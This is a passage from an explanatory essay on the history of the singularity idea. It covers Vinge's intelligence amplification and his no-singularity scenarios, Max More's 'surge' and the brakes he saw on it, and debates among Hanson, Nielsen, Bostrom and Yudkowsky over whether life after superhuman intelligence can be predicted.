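
Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who is certain AI will transform society has to assume that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will keep following its long-term patterns, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They object to this certainty because they do not think scientific evidence can settle these questions. They also mention the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the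 latest.

Fisher and Severini also argue that believing superhuman machines are inevitable can make them so. A government or company that thinks somebody is bound to build one has a strong reason to build it first. If such machines do become inevitable, the two write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed they were. Doubting that they are inevitable would give governments and companies more choice.

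This is a good reply to anyone who treats the outcome as fate, but it is a little unfair to Vinge. His claim begins with "if" and directly follows a discussion of why the singularity might never happen. The race he describes also does not depend entirely on belief in a singularity, since a company that only wants better software next year will push in the same direction. He gave strong reasons to expect pressure toward superhuman minds, but he did not show that no agreement could withstand it, because he never considered whether rivals might check on one another and all hold back.

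### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought bans were futile, so he looked for a better way to cross the threshold. He favoured using computers, networks and biology to make people more capable, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He reckoned that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

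Some of Vinge's proposals were modest, such as admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments and writing software that would let a group of people work as a kind of combined organism. Much stranger were his proposals for direct links to the brain. He wrote that a link carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. Because adding that much capacity to an adult brain would be extremely difficult, he suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were still growing.

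Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he hadn't. One reader of his draft warned that it would create a "rather sinister elite". Another objection was that a machine designed from scratch might be gentler than humans, who have evolved to be aggressive over millions of years. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge credited a version of this objection to his friend Mike Gannis and accepted it. He proposed to reduce the danger by encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and by spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. He still liked amplification because it might help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. That advantage would shrink if AI improved much faster than the people working with it.

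### If no singularity comes

Vinge treated his own forecast as uncertain. In another 2005 lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he told his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and presented the singularity as one of four scenarios. His 1993 dates had come largely from extrapolating such a trend.

Vinge explored the alternatives most fully in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a lecture he gave for the Long Now Foundation in February 2007. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. The most plausible way for it to fail, he thought, was that nobody would learn to write the software. Projects would fail more and more spectacularly, demand for faster chips would disappear, and by 2040 ageing enthusiasts would be in old people's homes, asking where the singularity was. He called this period the "Age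 of Failed Dreams".

He had already given the problem a half-serious formula, in which the usefulness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a computer gets a thousand times faster, and then a thousand times faster again, the second improvement adds no more usefulness than the first. Exponential progress in chips would then produce only linear progress in what computers could do.

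So far this looks like the weaker half of Vinge's thinking. In his 2003 notes, he suggested watching large software projects and the use of biological models in massively parallel computers. Neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, have since got around much of the difficulty because researchers train them instead of writing out every step. Klainerman, despite his doubts, describes AlphaEvolve, a system that improves algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying language model.

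If the software failed, Vinge saw three broad futures. Nuclear war might destroy civilisation. Humanity might enter a golden age, with a smaller population for a time and a high standard of living everywhere. He thought it much more plausible that civilisation would keep collapsing and recovering, in what he called the "Wheel of Time". According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary, his main worry was that humanity is running only one experiment, on one planet. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, and urged governments to reject any big programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to make launches at least ten times cheaper.

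He also recommended research into longer lives, because people who expected to be around in 500 years would naturally plan that far ahead. He doubted that humans would stay as they are even in the golden age. He thought it reasonable that the species would become "something greater" at some point over 20,000 or 50,000 years. Human life in its present form would still end, but perhaps too slowly for any generation to notice a threshold.

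## How did Max More and the Extropians define the singularity?

The Extropians thought of the singularity as a change people would bring about in themselves. More (2001) defined it in the third version of his lexicon of the group's vocabulary, which he had first compiled almost ten years earlier. In his definition, the singularity is a future moment or brief period when people's "self-guided evolutionary development" speeds up so much that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. The acceleration would come from nanotechnology (building machines with atomic precision), neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading (transferring a personality from a brain to a computer).

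More credited the term to Vinge and dated it to 1986, the year of *Marooned in Realtime*, though Vinge had published the idea three years earlier. More's definition leaves out the greater-than-human mind that was essential to Vinge's. AI is one of several possible causes in More's definition, so a transformation from nanotechnology and neuroscience alone would still count as a singularity.

The emphasis on "self-guided" is also More's own. He expected people to direct their own development, whereas natural selection changes a species without anyone choosing the result, and in Vinge's hard takeoff most people would have no say. "Self-Transformation" was one of the Extropians' five principles, and the lexicon has an entry for "morphological freedom", More's 1992 term for the ability to alter one's body at will through surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology or uploading.

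He was thinking more of individuals than of the species. The lexicon defines posthumans as people of unprecedented ability, potentially immortal and "self-programming". A transhuman is someone "actively preparing for becoming posthuman", so anyone could have been one in 2001 by planning ahead and using the enhancements available. Two months later, More used "transhuman" differently, for a stage of evolution between the human and the posthuman.

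More's definition says that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond the singularity, yet the same document describes posthumans, which is a little odd. Perhaps the word "reliably" makes the two consistent, since More could guess what posthumans would be like without putting much trust in the guess. He became more careful about this when he returned to the subject.

### A peak and a receding horizon

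Extropians did not all use "singularity" in More's sense. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, lists disagreeing with another Extropian about something as a typical Extropian trait. Two contributors, Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey, offered two definitions of the singularity that have very little in common.

One definition of the singularity is the time when technology progresses fastest. Eder and McCluskey describe a feedback loop in which a new technology such as farming supports more people, and more people invent the next technology sooner. This is close to von Foerster's reasoning about population. But Eder and McCluskey expected progress to slow down as it approached physical limits such as the speed of light. Progress must therefore be fastest at some point in between, which they called singular because it happens only once in human history.

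A simple model shows where that moment falls. Suppose a quantity has a ceiling of 100, and its yearly growth rate is 10 per cent multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unused. At a size of 10 it adds 0.9 a year, at 50 it adds 2.5, and at 90 it adds 0.9 again. Growth is fastest halfway to the ceiling, so people living through that moment could recognise it only if they knew where the ceiling was.

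No part of human life has to end at such a moment, and life might even become calmer afterwards. A singularity of this kind could therefore occur without being a threshold beyond which human life cannot continue in its present form.

Their other definition, which they attributed to Vinge, is the prediction horizon. They expected it to recede over time because "the horizon moves with us".

Even so, the FAQ gives about 2035 as the most common guess for the "near edge" of the singularity, and supports it with a calculation about computers. It assumes the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which comes to 10^17 bits a second. In 1998 the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 personal computers, which together managed about 2 × 10^12 bits a second. The brain was therefore about 50,000 times faster. If computers doubled in power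 for the same price every two years, they would catch up in 16 doublings, or 32 years, and total brainpower on Earth, human and electronic, would then start to climb steeply.

A tenfold error in the guesses about the brain moves the date by less than seven years. The calculation's main weakness is that it estimates when computers will match brains in raw power, and neither of the FAQ's definitions is about that. The first describes a horizon that moves along with people, which can't have a date, and the second describes the moment of fastest progress, which need not come when machines catch up with people.

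The contributors also mentioned "another interesting threshold", the self-replicating machine, which would turn a single investment into exponentially growing output. They thought even a machine that was 99 per cent capable of copying itself would have dramatic economic effects. That is plausible, because ordinary factories that had to supply only 1 per cent of each new machine's parts could support a hundred times as many machines.

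### More's three singularities

More and Kurzweil (2002) compared their views in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, an exchange on Kurzweil's website. When Kurzweil asked More to define the singularity, More replied that it meant different things to different people and gave three definitions.

More began with the prediction horizon, which he split into two versions. Some people expect the horizon to arrive on a particular date, often around 2035, because they think superintelligence will break all the old rules at once. Others accept that the horizon moves. More thought that faster change would reduce how far ahead people could see, but that the horizon would still move further into the future.

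The horizon can move further out even while foresight shrinks. Suppose that people in 2000 can say useful things about the next fifty years, up to 2050, and that this distance shrinks by six months every year. In 2040 they can see only thirty years ahead, but that takes them to 2070. The horizon moves further out as long as foresight shrinks by less than a year every year, although at six months a year people would still reach it in 2100. If foresight shrank by two years every year, the horizon would move closer, and people would reach it in 2025. Whether and when people reach it therefore depends on a rate that nobody has measured.

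More called his next definition the AI-Singularity, or Moravec's Singularity, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In this version, AI reaches the human level, immediately becomes superintelligent and then leaves humans behind, because it does not need what More called the "legacy hardware of humans". People have no guaranteed place in this future, though in the happier versions benevolent machines upload humans to raise them to the machines' level.

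More favoured defining the singularity as a surge, a rapid but continuous passage from the human to the posthuman condition. The rate of change, he wrote, "need not remotely approach infinity". He still called it a singularity because the transition would be very short by historical standards and would end in agelessness, superintelligence and the freedom to reshape one's own body, intellect and emotions. He also thought that people as they are today would probably understand little or nothing of the life that followed.

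The prediction horizon corresponds fairly well to the event horizon school in Yudkowsky's later scheme, and the AI-Singularity to his intelligence explosion school. But a surge involves more than his remaining school, accelerating change, because More's definition includes the end of the present human condition, which Yudkowsky's scheme leaves out. Computers could keep getting faster for centuries without producing a surge if people still aged, died and thought much as they do now.

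More told Kurzweil that he had come to the subject because he was dissatisfied with human limits, including those on intelligence, wisdom and emotional maturity. After he lost a teenage interest in psychic phenomena, he concluded that only science and technology could overcome those limits. He decided while still growing up that ageing and death were the first barrier to break. He liked Nietzsche's idea that human greatness lies in being "a bridge and not a goal".

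Von Neumann's threshold was environmental, because human activity outgrew the space available to it. More's could be called scientific, because people cross it by understanding the limits of the body and brain well enough to change them. More himself used the phrase "critical thresholds" for technical milestones along the way, in computer power and control over matter, which many enthusiasts expected around 2030.

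### Why a surge, and when?

More expected a surge partly because many fields were advancing together. He mentioned computing, materials science and bioinformatics, and said that information technology, neuroscience, biotechnology and nanotechnology were converging. If the change has many sources, it doesn't depend on a breakthrough at any one laboratory.

He also disagreed with Moravec about where superintelligence would come from. He admitted that a single runaway AI was entirely possible, but he thought it more likely that large networks of computers and their users would become superintelligent, or that people would do so through ever closer connections to machines. Vinge had listed both routes. He also expected biology to improve human intelligence in the early stages. People would take part in the change on all of these routes, and because they would adopt new abilities at different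 times, the change would be gradual.

None of this was inevitable in More's view. It would take vast amounts of work, some wisdom and some luck. Biological warfare might destroy humanity first, or cultures might turn against change in the name of stability and peace.

More would not name a date, but he expected the posthuman singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He thought computers would match the brain's hardware by about 2030 but was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow immediately. Kurzweil's date was about 2045, and he pointed out that their best guesses might be only five years apart. The larger difference was in how sure they were. More's range covers eighty years, and only its lower limit has passed.

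### Ending the human condition at a finite speed

A change can transform human life without ever being very fast. Suppose that in 2050 a treatment has stopped ageing in 1 per cent of the world's people, and that this share doubles every five years. By 2080 it has reached 64 per cent. Even in the last five years it rises by only about six percentage points a year, and someone following the news would see a medical treatment becoming more common. Yet in thirty years, about one generation, the world would have gone from almost everyone ageing to most people not ageing. Careers, marriage, inheritance and the reasons for having children would be different.

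More compared the surge to a phase transition, such as ice melting into water. A block of ice heated steadily melts gradually, with ice and water side by side for a while, but the result is as different from ice as if the block had melted instantly.

He expected the same kind of mixture among people. Some would be further along than others, and each person might become posthuman in stages. He thought it fairly likely that people would achieve "superlongevity" before superintelligence. In the example above, a family in 2070 might include a grandmother who had stopped ageing but thought no faster than before, a grandson with a brain implant and ordinary life expectancy, and an aunt who had refused both.

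The aunt in the example is a problem for the threshold sense. In 2080, 36 per cent of people are still ageing, so human life in its present form is less common but still possible. A surge could make it impossible if, for instance, employers and hospitals stopped catering for people who hadn't changed. More gave good reasons to think that many people would leave the human condition if they could, but fewer reasons to think that the rest would have to follow.

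In remarks quoted in 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), More complained that the singularity was "a little bit too 'singular'", because the idea depended on every technology taking off together and at the same pace. He now thought a technological surge might slow down and level off, or that there might be a series of them. If the first surge levelled off after people had conquered ageing but before anyone became superintelligent, humanity might spend centuries being neither human in the present sense nor posthuman in More's sense.

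By then he had drawn up a grid of ten scenarios, which combined five degrees of change with two ways each might come about. The degrees ranged from a reversal of technological progress to a full singularity with faster-than-exponential growth, and the surge was the second highest. A "voluntarist" future would emerge mostly from many separate choices, and an "authoritarian" one from central direction. The lexicon had assumed self-guided development, but the grid allowed for a surge that a government planned and imposed on its people.

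More changed how he used the word "singularity". In 1998 he wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." In 2002 he treated the surge as one kind of singularity and said that he expected it. In 2012 he contrasted the two again. The future he expected changed much less than his labels for it, but readers could quote him as either a believer in the singularity or a sceptic.

### Brakes

The 1998 remark comes from a comment on Vinge's essay. More had no doubt that AI would reach the human level, but he questioned whether it would quickly go much further and whether the world would then change within weeks.

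More argued that a human-level machine might think very fast but would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower minds. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. A single AI might think much faster than a single person, but researchers can also speed up their work by dividing it among many people. He thought that without better ideas about what intelligence is, improvement might take years, decades or even centuries.

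The comparison with a human research community may underestimate AI, because a new scientist takes decades to raise and train, while a program can be copied in minutes if the hardware is available. Max More thought that a few very fast human-level minds would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but still no radical break. The pace of progress therefore depends heavily on how quickly one such machine could become millions, which he did not discuss.

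Max More had stronger doubts about the effects on the world. He argued from economics that even a superintelligence would need a lot of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It might design a better power station in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to buy the land, get the permits and pour the concrete. It would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. He accepted that purely intellectual advances might face fewer constraints.

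On the Extropians' mailing list, the computer scientist Finney (1998) quoted the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that he and More had disputed Vinge's timing without getting much of an answer. Vinge had just referred More to his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which he said that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than their own brains. Vinge thought the resulting progress would look vertical to humans. Vinge's reply answers More's point about thinking speed, but not his point about money and cooperation.

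Finney himself worried that slow institutions might break, whereas More had assumed they would make the change smoother. If laboratories produced ideas far faster than society could absorb them, Finney argued, some people would race ahead, others would hang back, and still others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear" and warned that this kind of strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson replied that there had always been more good ideas than people could put into practice. He is right about the past, but the strain would grow if the gap between the fastest and slowest people widened.

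In 2002, More was helping companies deal with change, and he added examples from business. Firms had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became clear in the mid-1990s, because they had to reorganise their work first. Software for managing customer relationships had a notoriously high failure rate, which More blamed on poor planning and badly designed incentives for employees, since the programs themselves worked. Steel mills, electricity, the telephone and the internet had also taken decades to have widespread effects. He thought programming tools were improving slowly, too. AI systems now write a great deal of software, so that constraint, at least, has eased.

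### Stones in a stream

Kurzweil replied that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster. He measured the time from a technology's invention until a quarter of Americans were using it, and argued that this time was shrinking along with everything else. He said organisations that could not master change would not thrive. He compared cultural and religious opposition to stones in a stream, which the water flows around.

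His measure doesn't fully answer More's objection. It counts a company that has bought customer software as a user even if the sales staff ignore it, while More was talking about what happens after the purchase. People can buy a new device within weeks, but changing how thousands of employees work together may always take years. If so, the total delay would stop shrinking once it reached that minimum.

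Kurzweil had a better argument about substitutes. In 2002, during a fierce controversy over research on stem cells from human embryos, he predicted that the dispute would push scientists to find ways of converting one kind of cell directly into another. Four years later, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells without using embryos. More's example was fuel cells, which he said had been invented decades earlier and only then seemed ready to make a major contribution to energy supply. But almost a quarter of a century later, they still supply only a tiny share of the world's energy.

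The two also disagreed about whether slow parts of society hold back fast ones. Kurzweil observed that some people still ploughed with oxen and that this had not slowed down the chipmaker Intel. But Intel doesn't depend on those ploughs the way it depends on power stations, planning offices, universities and customers. A delay in any of these could slow it down unless it found an alternative.

More conceded, however, that people would eventually understand their own minds and societies well enough to change the habits that slowed progress. Progress would then speed up, though probably not until the singularity was very close. He suspected that Kurzweil's curves overestimated early progress and underestimated progress in the last stage, when practice would catch up with technology.

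If everyday life runs twenty years behind the best technology until 2040, and the gap then closes by 2050, people go from the technology of 2020 to that of 2050 in ten years. A surge that is slowed at first can therefore end more abruptly than one that is never slowed, and much of the smoothness that distinguishes More's picture from Vinge's disappears just before the end.

More had no formal model of the transition. He thought the factors slowing it might delay it by anywhere from a couple of years to twenty.

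### The argument in 2025

More returned to the subject in a series of newsletter posts, beginning with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June 2025. He still expected economic, organisational and psychological obstacles to turn an explosion into a surge. In *The Non-Singular Singularity*, posted that August, he tried again to sort out the meanings of the term. In one sentence he asked whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding both an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. In 2002 he had mostly been predicting which kind of singularity would happen, but now he was also asking which parts of it people could choose.

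A reader commenting on More's August post doubted that change was accelerating at all. American productivity grew by 110 per cent from 1950 to 1985 (about 2.1 per cent a year) but by only 79 per cent from 1985 to 2020 (about 1.7 per cent a year). It grew by 39 per cent from 1990 to 2005, and by 21 per cent in the next fifteen years. The reader claimed that for any two neighbouring periods of equal length since 1950, productivity grew faster in the earlier one. That is an overstatement, because productivity grew faster in the decade after 1995 than in the decade before it, as More had pointed out in 2002, but there is no long-term upward trend in growth.

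A reply, apparently from More, agreed that there was no sign yet of faster economic growth, though AI might change that. It added that many enthusiasts expected a phase change rather than a smooth exponential. If they are right, slow growth beforehand is only weak evidence against a singularity. But More himself had described a surge that would gather speed gradually, and in 2002 he thought the world was already at the "very near edge" of the transition. The productivity figures therefore count more against his view than against the prediction of a sudden leap.

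He can answer that the brakes are still on, but this answer fits almost any figures. If technology advances quickly and the economy doesn't, he can blame the brakes, and if the economy takes off, he can say the surge has begun. His upper limit of 2100 is easier to test, though testing it means waiting.

More has also become more cautious about AI. In *A conversation with Max More*, his old friend Giulio Prisco describes how their views have reversed since the 1990s. Prisco used to find the Extropians' timelines too optimistic, but recent AI has made him much more hopeful. More now doubts that language models will soon lead to superintelligence or solve problems as complex as ageing. He expects people to adopt new technology along a slow S-shaped curve because of regulation and culture.

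Both men admired AI's help with mathematical proofs and the driverless taxis of the company Waymo, but these achievements faced very different constraints. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and it took eleven years to open a fully driverless service to the public, in one American city. Driverless taxis need roads, licences and insurance, which proofs don't. AI agents have since done much more than help with proofs, as the Navier–Stokes solution of 2026 showed. This makes More's doubts about current AI harder to defend in mathematics than in medicine, where new treatments still need years of trials. It also fits his remark in 1998 that purely intellectual advances might be less constrained than others.

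### Waiting for rescue

More had another reason to dislike the idea of an instantaneous singularity. He told Kurzweil that people readily adopt beliefs that promise salvation, and that millions of Christians in the West expect a "rapture" that will carry off the saved. He feared that the singularity would attract the same hopes, especially if people imagined it happening on a particular date and as the inevitable result of other people's work. He liked Vinge and his ideas, but thought a phrase like "in the blink of an eye" came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

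He called these people "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of a distressing number of advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing before they died. The only good he saw in this was that it might replace even less reasonable beliefs.

More's own dates are a reason not to simply wait for the singularity. If it were equally likely to arrive in any year from 2020 to 2100, each additional year of life would raise a person's chance of seeing it by a little over one percentage point. More expected to be in his eighties or nineties by the time of his best guess, so he had good reason to exercise. And if the surge takes vast amounts of hard work, as he believed, a movement full of people waiting for it would delay or prevent it for everyone.

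More and Kurzweil agreed about passivity but disagreed about why people long for salvation. Kurzweil suggested that humans might have this inclination so that they could anticipate the singularity, and that religion might have hijacked the singularity rather than the reverse. More objected that this made it sound as if someone had given people the inclination for a purpose. He thought it was more likely a side effect of wanting to understand and solve problems, since people who feel helpless want to believe that somebody more powerful can help.

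The Extropians' enthusiasm for cryonics, which More prefers to call biostasis, fits poorly with this warning. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. According to Prisco, More thinks that anyone interested in the future should treat it as a "Plan A", a kind of emergency fund, because medical breakthroughs may come too late for his generation. Hibbert and colleagues include an argument for it from the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle: if you sign up and it works, you live, and in every other case you are dead anyway. Robert Munafo, who edited the FAQ selection, noted in 2010 that this argument strongly resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that people should live as though God exists because they have everything to gain and nothing to lose.

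Max More could fairly reply that cryonics takes planning and money, and that people who sign up can keep exercising. But once preserved, even the most active Extropian can only wait for other people to revive them.

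## Can anything be known about life beyond the threshold?

Vinge's best-known claim is that nobody can foresee life after the singularity. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* summarises it as the view that superintelligent machines would drive change so radical that "we cannot conceive of life" afterwards. Stewart Brand's *Vernor Vinge* reports that Vinge still thought the other side "unknowable" in 2007, when he lectured on futures without a singularity. If Vinge was right, people who sign up for cryonics are betting, without being able to know, that somebody after the singularity will be able and willing to revive them.

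The claim that nothing can be known about life beyond the threshold is very strong if taken literally, and people often confuse it with weaker ones. One weaker claim is that nobody can predict the details, though some people can get the broad outline right. Another is that today's theories will fail and people will need new ones. A third is that people will see less far ahead than they used to, while the horizon keeps moving, as More expected. In 1998 Vinge himself made a mild claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

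### Why a lesser mind can't predict a greater one

Vinge first encountered the problem as a writer. After his early story "Bookworm, Run!", he wanted to write a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. According to his account, quoted in the article *Vingean uncertainty* on the online forum LessWrong, he tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

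Campbell had a point, because a novelist has to supply a character's thoughts, so the character can't have better ideas than the novelist. But a forecaster doesn't need to know what anyone will be thinking, so the failed story supports only the claim about details.

The argument for the strong claim starts from the same difficulty. Suppose a person could predict everything a more intelligent mind would do. The person could then do the same things and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the other mind is more intelligent. So nobody can predict everything a more intelligent mind will do. If such minds decide what happens beyond the threshold, it seems to follow that nobody can predict anything there.

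The first part is sound, with a qualification. Anyone who always knew the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the person must do this without a machine, since anyone with a copy of the program could run it to find the move. A person could also work through the program by hand, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, reproducing one second of its work would take more than six years.

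The mistake comes at the end, in the move from "not everything" to "not anything".

### What a weak chess player can predict

A weak chess player facing a master can be almost certain of losing, but will often be wrong about the master's next move. A player who guesses each move correctly half the time has only about a one in a trillion chance of guessing forty in a row. Under the usual rating formula, someone rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 per cent of the available points.

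*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show where this confidence comes from. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random with those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are identical for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was poor, you conclude that it has found something you missed, whereas you would put the same move by RandomBlue down to your good luck.

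So the weak player can make this forecast without predicting individual moves, by knowing that the master is very good at chess and is trying to win.

If a mind is capable enough, our uncertainty about the outcome comes mostly from not knowing its goals. Suppose the master has made a private bet and is equally likely to be trying to win, lose or draw. She is as skilful as before and will probably get the result she wants, but her opponent can give each result only a one-in-three chance.

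A weak chess player who knows that a stronger opponent is trying to win still can't predict which pieces will be on the board when the game ends. That hardly matters in chess, but outside chess the losses could include people. Someone might correctly predict that a greater mind will cure a disease and still have no idea what it will do to patients, hospitals or governments on the way.

Some prediction is possible even when goals are unknown. *Vingean uncertainty* imagines people finding a huge alien machine whose purpose they can't guess. If it contained superconducting cables, they could still infer that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. But they would learn little from this about how the builders would treat anyone in the way.

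Chess is also unusually well defined. David Manheim points out in *davidmanheim s shortform* that superhuman chess programs still play by the rules of chess, so people can mostly follow the games afterwards. He is less sure about move 37, a famous surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo, which may be beyond human understanding or may just belong to a style that people have since learned. He thinks greater minds might become impossible to understand at all in a field with no fixed rules.

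### Goldfish and insects

The most thorough examination of the strong claim took place in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment because conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. Thirteen accepted, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed for two weeks on the Extropians' mailing list. Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but this time critics most often challenged his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

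Vinge compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they apparently can't think abstractly. Humans have general language and reasoning, he argued, so they can understand the general nature of many kinds of mind, including minds more capable than their own. Groups of people also understand things that none of their members do. He expected the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than an opaque wall.

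Hanson's argument gives more reason to think people could understand what lies beyond the threshold than to think they could predict it. A student may follow a proof that she could never have found, but only after someone has shown it to her. Similarly, people might come to understand a greater mind if it explained itself, but that would not help anyone predict the result decades earlier. Hanson would reply that existing sciences of mind and computation already provide many of the concepts needed.

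Finney questioned a similar analogy, between humans and insects. Insects don't understand anything in the human sense, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world, and he thought this model worked reasonably well for dealing with people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom would catch them, while lice and cockroaches have long lived off people. Humans might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

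This is a clever improvement on the analogy, but it is less comforting than it looks. A butterfly's instincts may save it from human actions that resemble older dangers, such as a child chasing it with a net. But they don't warn it of some actions that determine whether there will be any butterflies next year, such as a farmer ploughing up the meadow.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no more intelligent than a person, and that the rest of its mind would give it extraordinarily good intuition. People could perhaps understand what such a being decided without understanding where its ideas came from.

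Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The two then disagreed about timing. Hanson thought most people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world very hard to imagine now, whereas Vinge expected such a change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

### Physics

The physicist Michael Nielsen considers a future at least partly predictable if people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. For example, nobody could be certain before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable.

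By that standard, the strong claim is hard to express. It seems to require giving every outcome the same probability, but those probabilities depend on how one divides the outcomes. Extinction has a probability of one half if the only other outcome is survival, but one third if survival is split into remaining unchanged and becoming posthuman. People who knew nothing about life beyond the threshold would have no reason to prefer either list.

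Nielsen argued that people can already say a good deal about what greater minds won't do. Relativity implies that a signal faster than light could carry messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible even for greater minds. People can also find new limits without new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

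Nielsen's computing example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which involves working out what an enormous circuit produces from a compact description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, although the proof doesn't cover them. Faster computers help little with problems like this. If each extra symbol in a problem doubles the work, a computer a billion times faster can handle only about thirty more symbols in the same time.

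Chaos limits prediction for greater minds as well. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about the position of a pinball bouncing between round disks grows about fivefold at each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown about 244 million times, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. A mind that could measure the ball's position a million times more precisely could predict fewer than nine more bounces.

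Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could reach, contrary to what a character guesses in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. But knowing that nobody will travel faster than light doesn't help predict whether people will still marry, vote or grow old. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting" and was unsure how much anyone could say about future institutions.

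### Competition and values

Economics and natural selection may reveal more about how greater minds would live. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers a society of intelligent programs that share limited computing power. Those that want more of it will generally get more and spread. Suppose only 1 per cent at first want resources above all else, and their numbers grow 10 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. They would be about half the population after 48 years and more than 99 per cent after a century. A forecaster could predict this without knowing what the others wanted.

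The prediction requires many independent minds with different goals, which they pass on to their successors. Hutter notes that a powerful world government or a single collective mind might prevent competition among them. Bostrom also thought economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, but suspected there might not be several independent ones.

If there were only one superintelligence, Bostrom would look at its values to predict the future. People will create the first superintelligence or become it themselves, so they should be able to influence its values, and its advanced technology would let it reshape the world according to those values. He imagined the future as a set of tracks, each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies one plausible set of values. Once events are on a track, they continue to its end.

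Bostrom recognised the limits of making predictions from a superintelligence's values. Someone might be sure that it would maximise pleasure and still be unable to work out what the universe would then look like, or imagine how such intense pleasure would feel. His approach also assumes that the creators give the machine the values they intend, and he acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake. A forecast based on the intended values could then be wrong.

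Bostrom predicted that almost any superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the sphere would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Astronomers have found no sign of such a sphere, so either nobody in our part of the universe has yet built a superintelligence of this kind or Bostrom's prediction is wrong. Vinge had once suggested that alien civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with, but in his replies he thought self-destruction better explained why we have found no sign of them.

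The Australian writer Damien Broderick thought that perhaps none of the lessons of history would offer guidance after the middle of the 21st century, except the rules of game theory and the laws of physics. But he took this as a reason to think harder now. If people postponed their analysis because the subject was too frightening or too silly, they would lose the chance to keep their "hands on the reins".

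### Complexity and simplicity

Yudkowsky gave the fullest defence of the strong claim and thought even Broderick's two exceptions might not last. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (1998), he described two barriers to understanding, which he called complexity and simplicity.

Yudkowsky introduced the complexity barrier to answer another commenter, Damien Sullivan, who argued that human minds are general-purpose computers and so could, given enough time and data, understand anything a greater mind could do. Yudkowsky replied that following each step of a process is different from understanding the whole. He imagined a computation that requires a machine with at least a quintillion internal states. The human brain has about a hundred trillion connections, one ten-thousandth as many. A person with unlimited paper and time could carry out the steps one by one but could never hold the overall pattern in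 mind.

That does seem to be a real limit on what one person can understand. But it is a weaker argument against prediction, because complicated processes often have simple results. Anyone can predict that water in a kettle will boil without tracking all its molecules. Yudkowsky himself thought that superhuman minds might outwardly follow a few simple rules, and said he might even bet on it.

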